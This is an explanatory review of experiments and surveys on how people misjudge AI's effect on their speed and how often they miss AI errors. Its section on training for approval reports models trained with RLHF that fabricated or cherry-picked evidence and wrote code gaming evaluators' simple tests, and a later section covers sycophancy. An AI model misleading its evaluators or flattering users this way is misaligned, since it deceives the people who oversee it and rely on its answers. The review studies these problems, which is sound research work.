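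The estimated speedup was smaller for the new programmers than for the returning ones, which is a little odd because the new programmers worked on a more varied set of projects, including smaller and younger ones. If familiarity and large projects caused the slowdown in 2025, AI should have helped the new programmers more. The intervals are wide enough that the difference could be chance, or the new programmers may have kept more of the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment.

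METR thinks AI was probably speeding up open-source programmers by early 2026, but it is unclear whether they still misjudge the effect. The account of the second trial doesn't give the average speedup the programmers felt, so it can't be compared with the measured one. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported a median threefold speed gain, but they were different people doing different work.

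Researchers can reduce the selection problem, but the fixes have drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. Giving everyone the same task stops programmers from choosing which tasks to submit, but then they are no longer doing their own work. METR also considers having each person use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Nobody could then hold back individual tasks, but even more of the AI enthusiasts would probably refuse to join.

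### Expected savings on very short tasks

Selection is less of a problem in experiments that give people set tasks. Yu and colleagues ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 American adults in total, using 24 tasks that each take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and summarising a short article. The AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

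In the study that measured time, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, either alone or with the chatbot as the experimenters randomly assigned. Yu and colleagues say that there is a speedup illusion when

t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

where t_H is the average time a person takes alone, t_A is the average time with AI, and the hats mark predictions. The predicted times were 99.0 seconds alone and 43.3 with AI, a saving of 55.7. The actual times were 93.7 and 86.2, a saving of 7.5, which is small enough to be chance.

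People predicted their unaided times quite well, but tasks with AI took about twice as long as they predicted. This is evidence against the idea that people feel faster with AI because they overestimate how long the work would take without it, at least for tasks of a minute or two. The result may be different for tasks that take an afternoon.

Yu and colleagues split the time with AI into three parts:

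t_A = t_P + t_M + t_R

for writing the prompt, waiting for the model, and reading and using its answer. Prompting took 48.7 seconds and reading 37.6, which together account for practically all of the time. The wait was only 2.9 seconds in a companion experiment with a similar set-up. Perhaps people think of how fast the chatbot answers and forget that they have to write the question and read the reply. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 60 seconds alone and 70 with AI. They could have reduced the prompting time by pasting in the instructions, and 41% of the prompts were pasted, but even so it was quicker to do the easy tasks by hand.

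In the AI condition, people had to send a chatbot at least one prompt, even to add two numbers. This might seem unfair, since people with a choice could answer without AI. Another of the studies gave people that choice, and they used AI on 38% of the easy tasks. A separate group, asked what they would prefer, had chosen AI for only 20% of them. Yu and colleagues detected no time savings among the people who used AI.

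The third study tested whether using AI corrects the mistake. Most of its 592 participants were first assigned to do two tasks either with AI or alone. All of them then did two easy tasks, for which they could choose to use AI, and rated how far they agreed that doing such tasks alone was faster. Working alone was in fact faster, and both groups tended to agree that it was, but those who had started with AI agreed less. They also chose AI for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had started alone. So using AI weakened a correct belief, though the study measured this only within a single session and with a rating, which is cruder than a prediction in seconds.

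*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the companion experiment, which had 1,237 participants and similar results. People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds, but there was no clear saving on average, though the harder tasks went 26 seconds faster. People still found the work easier with AI, rating their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Across the tasks, effort and time were only weakly correlated (0.26).

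The worst case was a logic problem in which people had to construct an argument of the same form as an example. They predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by nearly two minutes, because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow, and people spent far more time reading them than writing the prompt.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate the time AI saves partly because working with it takes less effort. But the people in their study were making predictions, so effort could have influenced them only through their earlier use of AI. In Becker and colleagues' trial, programmers still misjudged AI's effect on their speed after doing the work.

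### A trial where people may have guessed too low

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which make Copilot. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers to each write a simple web server in JavaScript, and gave 45 of them Copilot. They timed each programmer from opening the assignment until the code passed twelve automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

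Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the survey. They averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. All four people who took more than 300 minutes worked without Copilot, but the result holds when Peng and colleagues exclude them.

Programmers who used Copilot estimated afterwards that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average. Peng and colleagues call this an underestimate because the experiment measured a 55.8% reduction in time, but the two figures may not be in the same units. A 35% increase in output per hour is a 26% reduction in time, and a 55.8% reduction in time is a 126% increase in output per hour. Whether the programmers meant output per hour or time saved, their estimate was below the experiment's best estimate but inside its confidence interval, so they may have been right.

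The group without Copilot watched a one-minute video advertisement for the tool and guessed how much it would have helped them. Their average guess was also 35%. An hour or so of using Copilot seems to have taught people no more about its effect on their speed than the video did. The people with Copilot never wrote the server without it, so they had nothing to compare with.

| Trial | Saving expected without having done the work | Saving estimated after doing it | Measured change in time |
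|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, own programming projects | 24% | 20% | 19% longer |
| Peng and colleagues, simple web server | 26% or 35%, depending on what people meant | The same | 56% shorter |
| Yu and colleagues, very short tasks | 56% | Not asked in seconds | 8% shorter, possibly chance |

The measured effects in the two programming trials differ by 75 percentage points, but the estimates people gave after doing the work differ by at most 15. People in both trials seem to have reported roughly what they expected a helpful tool to do. If so, they give a moderately optimistic estimate that hardly depends on the true effect, so they overestimate AI's effect on their speed when it helps little and underestimate it when it helps a lot. Two trials with different questions and different kinds of programmer can't establish this, but it fits the results better than a constant bias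 in AI's favour does.

### Who saves time, and on which tasks

The programmers in Peng and colleagues' experiment wrote a small program from scratch, and the less experienced ones seemed to gain more from AI, though the evidence was weak. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' experiment maintained large projects they knew well, and AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well. Newer trials outside ordinary programming mostly fit the same pattern.

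Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, had 50 designers and 50 product managers make three changes to the design of a social media app. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which turns written requests into working designs. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. Participants with access to the tool took about 20% less time on average. Product managers saved 35% of their total time. Designers saved 17%, but this result was barely statistically significant. In another version of the analysis, the designers' saving shrank to three minutes and could be due to chance. Designers clearly saved time only on the longest task, building a panel of comments that opens when a user clicks an icon.

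This trial had its own selection problem because it timed only finished tasks. Many product managers could not finish the comment panel without AI, and having AI raised their chance of finishing it by 38 percentage points. The slowest people therefore dropped out of the unaided average but often stayed in the AI-aided one, so Stewart and colleagues probably understate how much time the product managers saved.

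They asked participants how easy the tasks were, but not how much time they thought they had saved. Product managers found the tasks easier with AI and designers noticed no clear difference, which matches their measured times. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a much smaller test in which perceived ease also matched speed. On the first of two days, robotics developers with an AI agent took at least as long on every task as those without one, finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, and rated the tasks as slightly harder. The test had too few people to support much of a conclusion about agents in robotics, but it suggests that people do sometimes notice when AI isn't helping. Perceived ease tracked speed fairly well in these two trials but poorly in Yu and colleagues' companion experiment.

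The measured benefit of AI also depends on when the experiment stops measuring. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group lost most of its advantage. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse than the chatbot group.

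These students reported that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A trial that stopped after the first task would have recorded a clear gain for the agent and missed the disadvantage that appears whenever someone has to change the code by hand.

Estimates of time saved can also easily omit the time people spend checking the AI's work. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo notes that this counts only the time the model takes. On these tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed each one would be at most about 3.6 times faster (404 ÷ (4.5 + 109)). If the expert has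 to redo every draft that doesn't beat their own work, the speedup falls to about 1.1 times.

Better models can raise the lower figure by producing fewer bad drafts, but the ceiling rises only if people review faster or review less. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a report that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A timed trial that didn't inspect the reports would record a larger saving for the second analyst.

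Many studies don't time the work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, reports that 65% of the measures of process and organisation are measures of time, and that these rest on participants' perceptions as often as on objective records. The objective measures differ so much in what they time that readers can usually compare only the direction of the results. When the measures are based on perception, even the direction may be wrong, as it was for Becker and colleagues' programmers.

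## Experiments on whether people notice when AI is wrong

An analyst who accepts an AI draft after six minutes saves time but may miss two wrong figures in it. To measure how often people miss such errors, some experimenters use exam questions, others secretly instruct a chatbot to give wrong answers, and others have specialists inspect finished code for security flaws. People accepted a lot of wrong output in nearly all of these experiments, though most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

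### Confidence in the AI's answers

Steyvers and colleagues had 301 American adults judge answers from three language models. GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (2024) answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each was correct. Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, and the researchers told those judging trivia not to look anything up.

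Participants overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, where 0.5 is guessing. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. So the models contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

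Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. With a more typical mix of questions, the participants' high confidence would have been closer to the models' actual accuracy, though the participants might have been no better at spotting wrong answers.

A second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra reasoning didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements. Fluency or the effort heuristic could explain the added trust, but people may also have reasonably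 thought that an answer with reasons is more likely to be right.

People were also less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". In a simulation that matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, their calibration and discrimination improved, but they still didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly, because they didn't know what to put instead of the answers they doubted. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. For people who know this little about a subject, going along with the model is sensible even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

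### Confidence in one's own answers

People who work with AI usually hand in work they produced together, so they also have to judge how well they did with its help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and a chatbot running GPT-4o. Participants had to prompt the chatbot at least once per question. On average, they thought they had got about 17 questions right but had got about 13, which was three more than people in an earlier study who took the same test without AI.

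A second study with 452 people, which had its own comparison group without AI, found the same pattern. Participants overestimated their performance even though the study paid them for judging it accurately.

Without AI, the people who do worst on this test tend to overestimate their scores most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this effect disappeared when participants used AI. Strong and weak participants overestimated their scores to a similar degree, perhaps because they all got similar help and their scores depended less on their own ability.

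Participants who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This result may not apply to AI researchers, because the measure is a questionnaire for non-experts in which people rate their own knowledge. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test performance.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a final test of six problems, and all five groups underestimated their scores on average. The group without AI underestimated by 0.93 problems, and the group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The other three groups had various incentives and prompts to reflect. The differences among the five groups could easily be due to chance. AI access therefore doesn't always make people overrate themselves, and the four-point overestimate in Fernandes and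 colleagues' study may depend on the test they used.

Participants in the 2026 experiment were also fairly good at telling which of their own answers were right. Their average discrimination was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the ordinary assistant, higher than the 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues measured for people judging a model's answers. People may find it easier to judge answers they worked on themselves, but the two studies used different questions, and discrimination scores depend on question difficulty.

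### Following faulty advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled when the AI was wrong, unlike Steyvers and colleagues or Fernandes and colleagues. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the bat and the ball. Hidden instructions made a chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting answer to others, in an equally confident tone. Because the errors were planted, the results depend less on how old the model is than the results of most other experiments here.

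In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time.

That 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong advice was the answer people were already inclined to give, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. It was 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles with faulty advice, including those on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, the drop on those was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So in roughly a quarter of the cases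 where people asked for help and got a wrong answer, they would have been right without it.

People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Shaw and Nave emphasise that this happened although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. But access to the chatbot also raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%, so some of the added confidence had a basis. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, still rose from about 20 points to about 26.

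Participants' confidence did not clearly fall as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Their ratings were still somewhat useful, since a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being correct.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. It was more common among people who said they trusted AI and less common among those who did well on a short reasoning test.

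### Payment, feedback and good advice that people ignored

The second experiment tested the effect of a 30-second limit on each puzzle. The third tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had been correct. The others got no rewards for correct answers and no feedback. The table shows the share of the chatbot's answers that people followed after consulting it.

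| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

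Payment and feedback made people reject faulty advice about twice as often and follow correct advice slightly more often, so they weren't just becoming more suspicious of all advice. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people can learn to tell good AI answers from bad ones.

Payment and feedback protected participants from faulty advice less than the table suggests. Each participant also tried one puzzle without the chatbot. Those with payment and feedback solved 64.2% of these puzzles but only 45.5% of the ones with faulty advice, a loss of about 19 points. The other participants solved 42.4% and 30.7%, a loss of about 12 points. Payment and feedback therefore made people more accurate in general, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from bad advice. People who try harder solve more puzzles by themselves, so there are more correct answers that bad advice can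 change.

Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Feedback may have mattered more, since people in Fernandes and colleagues' second study still overestimated themselves when they were paid for accuracy. If so, Shaw and Nave's result is less encouraging for work in which people rarely find out whether they were right.

People also lost out by ignoring good advice, but they lost more by not consulting the chatbot at all. Once they had consulted it, they followed most of its correct answers, at least when they weren't short of time. Among participants without payment or feedback in the third experiment, those who used the chatbot at most once solved 47.6% of the puzzles for which it would have given the correct answer, while regular users solved 77.2%.

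The fairer comparison includes the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, because people who avoided it couldn't know when it would be right. Assuming correct and faulty advice were equally common, regular users got 52% right overall and the others 45%. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time seems to have been worth using, because the puzzles were hard and most people's first answers were often wrong too. With payment and feedback, the two groups were about level, with regular users at 63% and the others at 65%. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may also have differed in ability.

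### Consultants given a task that GPT-4 did badly

Many of Shaw and Nave's participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, who mostly could do the work themselves. Some used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and others worked without AI. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing a new product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality.

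The researchers also chose a business case that GPT-4 handled badly because solving it required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer. In the two groups with GPT-4, one of which also got an introduction to writing prompts, 60.0% and 70.6% did, an average drop of 19.2 points. So at least about 23% of the consultants who would have been right without AI (19.2 ÷ 84.5) were wrong with it, and the share is higher if AI also helped some who would otherwise have been wrong.

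People who can do a task themselves may still not notice when AI does it badly. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which tasks were beyond GPT-4. The consultants probably thought the business case was the kind of work it did well. A current model might well solve that case, but people would still have to guess its limits.

### Programmers and security flaws

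Security is a useful test of judgement about code because an insecure program can still work. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave security tasks to 47 students and professionals. Some had an assistant running Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They wrote less secure code than those without it but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts did better, according to the summary in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026).

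Other experiments from the same period found less harm. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, and serious security bugs were at most 10% more common among those with Codex. Asare and colleagues studied 25 people and found that GitHub Copilot made their code more secure on the harder of two problems and had no clear effect on the easier one. The tools were also changing. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes a 2023 replication which found that the share of insecure code suggestions had dropped from about 37% to 27%.

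In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 44 professional programmers. Each did one task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The programmers knew the researchers would assess security.

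Copilot helped programmers a lot in getting their programs to work. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 programmers with Copilot succeeded, taking 23 minutes on average. Only 10 of the 22 without it succeeded, and they took 62 minutes on average. But none of the programs the researchers inspected was fully secure, whether written with AI or without it. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker could have impersonated the server.

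Most programmers thought they had solved the tasks securely. Only 3 of 44 disagreed after using Copilot, compared with 8 of 44 after working alone. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but it could be due to chance. It may also have arisen because more of the programmers without Copilot failed to get the Gmail program working and so had less reason to call it secure. Because every program had flaws, the experiment shows that programmers were overconfident, but not whether they would have rated a secure program more highly than an insecure one.

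Only two of the programmers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to review the finished Gmail program and got several sound recommendations, but ended the task without acting on them. The other told Copilot to behave like a security expert and got code with all three flaws that the researchers had found in the connection task, including one that made the code accept any server's certificate. Copilot fixed that flaw when the programmer asked it to check again. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on observations of and interviews with 15 professional engineers, similarly concludes that assistants leave out security measures unless users ask for them.

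Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, found no sign that AI made code less secure. They had 159 programmers build a small web application with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Out of five common security flaws, the working programs avoided an average of 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The improvement with Gemini was not statistically significant after adjustment. It came mainly from better password storage, which 40% of programmers without AI got wrong, compared with about 19% of those with it. Around 95% of programs in every group were open to forged requests from other websites.

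The harm to security that Perry and colleagues found in 2022 did not recur in either newer experiment. Only Mousavi and colleagues retested for overconfidence, because Jost and colleagues did not compare participants' beliefs about their programs with the flaws in them. Mousavi and colleagues found a lot of overconfidence in both conditions. Neither experiment used today's coding agents, which write much more of the code themselves.

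### Which kinds of expertise help

The programmers in Jost and colleagues' study had very different backgrounds, and those with more programming experience tended to write more secure code. A typical step up in experience was associated with 23% or 43% higher odds of avoiding a flaw (the paper gives both figures). Several experienced programmers said they checked and corrected Gemini's suggestions. Experience may also have helped in other ways, as it would without AI.

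A background in security didn't help. Without AI, programmers with and without one scored almost the same, at 1.81 and 1.80. With the paid version of Gemini, those with a security background averaged 2.00 and those without averaged 2.68. This could be chance, especially as a single course counted as a security background. But it could mean that people with some security knowledge rejected good suggestions, while those without it accepted them. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough to judge it, which was reasonable if Gemini was better at security than most of the participants.

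Jost and colleagues report that in Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the AI's output. That caution was probably useful with a model as weak as Codex, but it can lower the quality of the work once the model is better than the person using it.

These results suggest that skill at a task helps people notice AI errors, though less than one might hope, and that general knowledge of AI may not help at all. None of these experiments had scientists or machine-learning researchers review AI output in their own field. The consultants are the closest comparison, but they were using AI to produce an answer under experimental conditions. A researcher with a week to look for errors in somebody else's result might catch many more.

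### Why training for approval can produce persuasive errors

In the experiments described so far, a model made the errors by accident or experimenters planted them. Training could also make a model's errors harder to notice. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

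Suppose a rater has three minutes to check an answer about a long story. The rater can't read everything, so they approve wrong answers more often when those answers include a convincing quotation. The reward model learns that convincing quotations predict approval. When the answering model happens to produce a wrong answer with such a quotation, it gets a high score. Training then makes similar answers more likely, even if nobody intends this and the model has no goal of deceiving people.

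The incentive can be written as

approval = p·a + (1 − p)·c

where p is the chance that an answer is right, a is the chance that the rater approves a right answer, and c is the chance that the rater approves a wrong one, which is the false acceptance rate. Training can raise approval by making more answers right (raising p) or by making wrong answers more convincing (raising c). If p is 0.5, a is 0.8 and c is 0.4, then increasing p by 0.1 adds 4 percentage points of approval, and increasing c by 0.1 adds 5. Persuasion pays better than accuracy. If raters check more carefully, so that c is only 0.1, the same increases add 7 and 5 points, and accuracy pays better.

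In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained one small model, with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long stories and another of the same size to write programs. They used two reward models for the story questions. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

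After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though these were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, the false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. On the programs, it rose by 18 points. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. Here too, paying evaluators more for correct judgements was not enough to prevent these errors.

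Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The code cut the stories so short that, they estimated, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. The model therefore had almost no way to increase p in the equation and could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When they reran the training, their model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

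They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In the programming set-up they found a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

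*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that withholding the stories from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check long sources. The second point fairly describes some work, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary training and did not mention these restrictions. Chandna and colleagues' results suggest that a model may learn to be right instead if it has access to the facts and the reward model can check them.

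The critique affects the experiment's conclusions about training more than its conclusions about people. Evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model's training, even with the stories in front of them. So models can learn to make errors that people miss, at least when the models can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't depend on it. It is still uncertain how often ordinary training creates those conditions.

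A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), gives some support to the broader worry. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and statements that are true but misleading. On political questions, vague wording increased by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. These figures describe the text, so they don't show how many readers were misled.

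There is more evidence on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users instead of telling them the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering to be reliable. A researcher who asks such a model to check an argument may get agreement and mistake it for an independent opinion.

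Training can also reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the later stages of training, and found that the newer one agreed with users' false claims about a tenth as often. In another pair of models, further training on comparisons between better and worse answers made sycophancy 3.6 times as common. Yet the internal components involved in sycophancy changed little in either pair.

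## Surveys and work records

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few hours and used outdated models. Surveys and work records can cover months of ordinary work with current tools, including research inside AI companies. But survey respondents have to guess how their work would have gone without AI, and a count of code or running agents doesn't show how much the work was worth.

### Three kinds of uplift

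Survey answers are hard to compare because people can correctly give quite different figures for the same working day. Suppose a researcher used to spend an eight-hour day on experiments. AI now makes experiments 1.2 times faster and cuts the time to build a dashboard from ten hours to one. The researcher spends one hour building the dashboard and the other seven on experiments. The dashboard is worth as much to the project as 1.5 hours of experiments were before AI, and the seven hours of experiments produce what 8.4 hours did before.

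| Kind of uplift | What it compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | Time for the old day's work, without and with AI | 8 ÷ (8 ÷ 1.2) | 1.2 |
| In value | Worth of the new day's work and of the old day's | (8.4 + 1.5) ÷ 8 | About 1.24 |
| On new tasks | Time for the new day's work, without and with AI | (8.4 + 10) ÷ 8 | 2.3 |

If asked how much longer today's work would have taken without AI, the researcher would correctly say 2.3 times as long. An experimenter who timed the same researcher on ordinary experiments would measure a speedup of only 1.2 times. The researcher would look self-deceived, even though the two figures measure different things.

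METR proposed these definitions in May 2026 and argued that, under some simplifying assumptions, they always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this in *Formal Uplift* using a result that economists developed in the 1920s to measure the cost of living. The first inequality holds because people can always keep doing what they did before. With AI, the researcher can finish the old day's experiments in 6 hours and 40 minutes, fill the rest of the day with more experiments, and produce 1.2 times the old value. If they choose to build a dashboard instead, the new day must be worth at least that much.

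The second inequality holds because people could have done the new mix of work before AI, only more slowly. Without AI, the researcher would have finished 1/2.3 of the new day's work in eight hours. They chose to run experiments instead, so the experiments must have been worth at least as much as that work. The new day is therefore worth at most 2.3 times as much as the old one.

The uplift in value depends on how much the dashboard is worth. An hour of experiments with AI is worth 1.2 of the old hours, so the researcher should build the dashboard only if it is worth at least that much. It must also be worth less than ten of the old hours, or the researcher would have built it before AI. The uplift in value is 1.2 if the dashboard is worth 1.2 old hours, and it approaches 2.3 as the dashboard's value approaches ten.

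The proof assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. It also assumes that people choose the most valuable tasks and know how much AI helps with each. The second assumption is a problem because people's beliefs about how much AI helps are what is in doubt. If the researcher overrates the dashboard and it is worthless, the day is worth 8.4 of the old hours, an uplift of 1.05, which is less than the 1.2 they would have gained by sticking to experiments. METR accepts that mistakes like this could reverse the order, as could time spent learning tools for later use.

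The gap between the limits widens as AI improves at some tasks and not others. In METR's example, an engineer splits the day equally between documents and code. If AI doubles coding speed, the uplift is 1.33 on old tasks and 1.5 on new ones. If AI makes coding five times faster, the figures rise to 1.67 and 3.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people take on only because AI has made it quick. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors started making apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. An app that would have taken months took minutes, which can feel like an enormous productivity gain. But the author had rarely written such apps before, which suggests they were never worth much compared with the time they took. People can be right about how much time AI saved them and still overestimate how much they gained.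 Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks partly explain why some workers say AI makes them two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become. One question was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers to the three questions were between 1.4 and 2, as one would expect if people spent some of their saved time on less valuable tasks.

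METR had expected an even larger difference between speed and value. If an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up anything else, the speed gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website adds little value. The difference may have been smaller than expected because few respondents worked like this, or because they found it hard to separate value from speed. The questions do seem to have been difficult, because METR designed two of the value questions to produce equivalent answers and they didn't.

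Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. In Becker and colleagues' trial, which was under way that month, programmers were slower with AI but believed it had saved them 20% of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The respondents' recollection of early 2025 is therefore close to what those programmers believed, and more favourable than the trial's measurements suggest. This is only weak evidence that the respondents are mistaken, because they did different work and were asked about value instead of speed.

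METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know better than most people that programmers in the trial misjudged their speed, and METR leans towards thinking that this made their answers more realistic. But their work may suit AI less well, or they may have overcorrected. If AI has doubled the value of someone's work, for example, an answer of 1.2 is too low.

METR also examined the seven respondents who gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It looked at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of their work didn't fit its sense of what AI agents could do. Another respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information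 to judge the remaining two. These were the most extreme answers, where one would expect exaggeration, so the check provides little evidence about people who answered 1.5 or 2.

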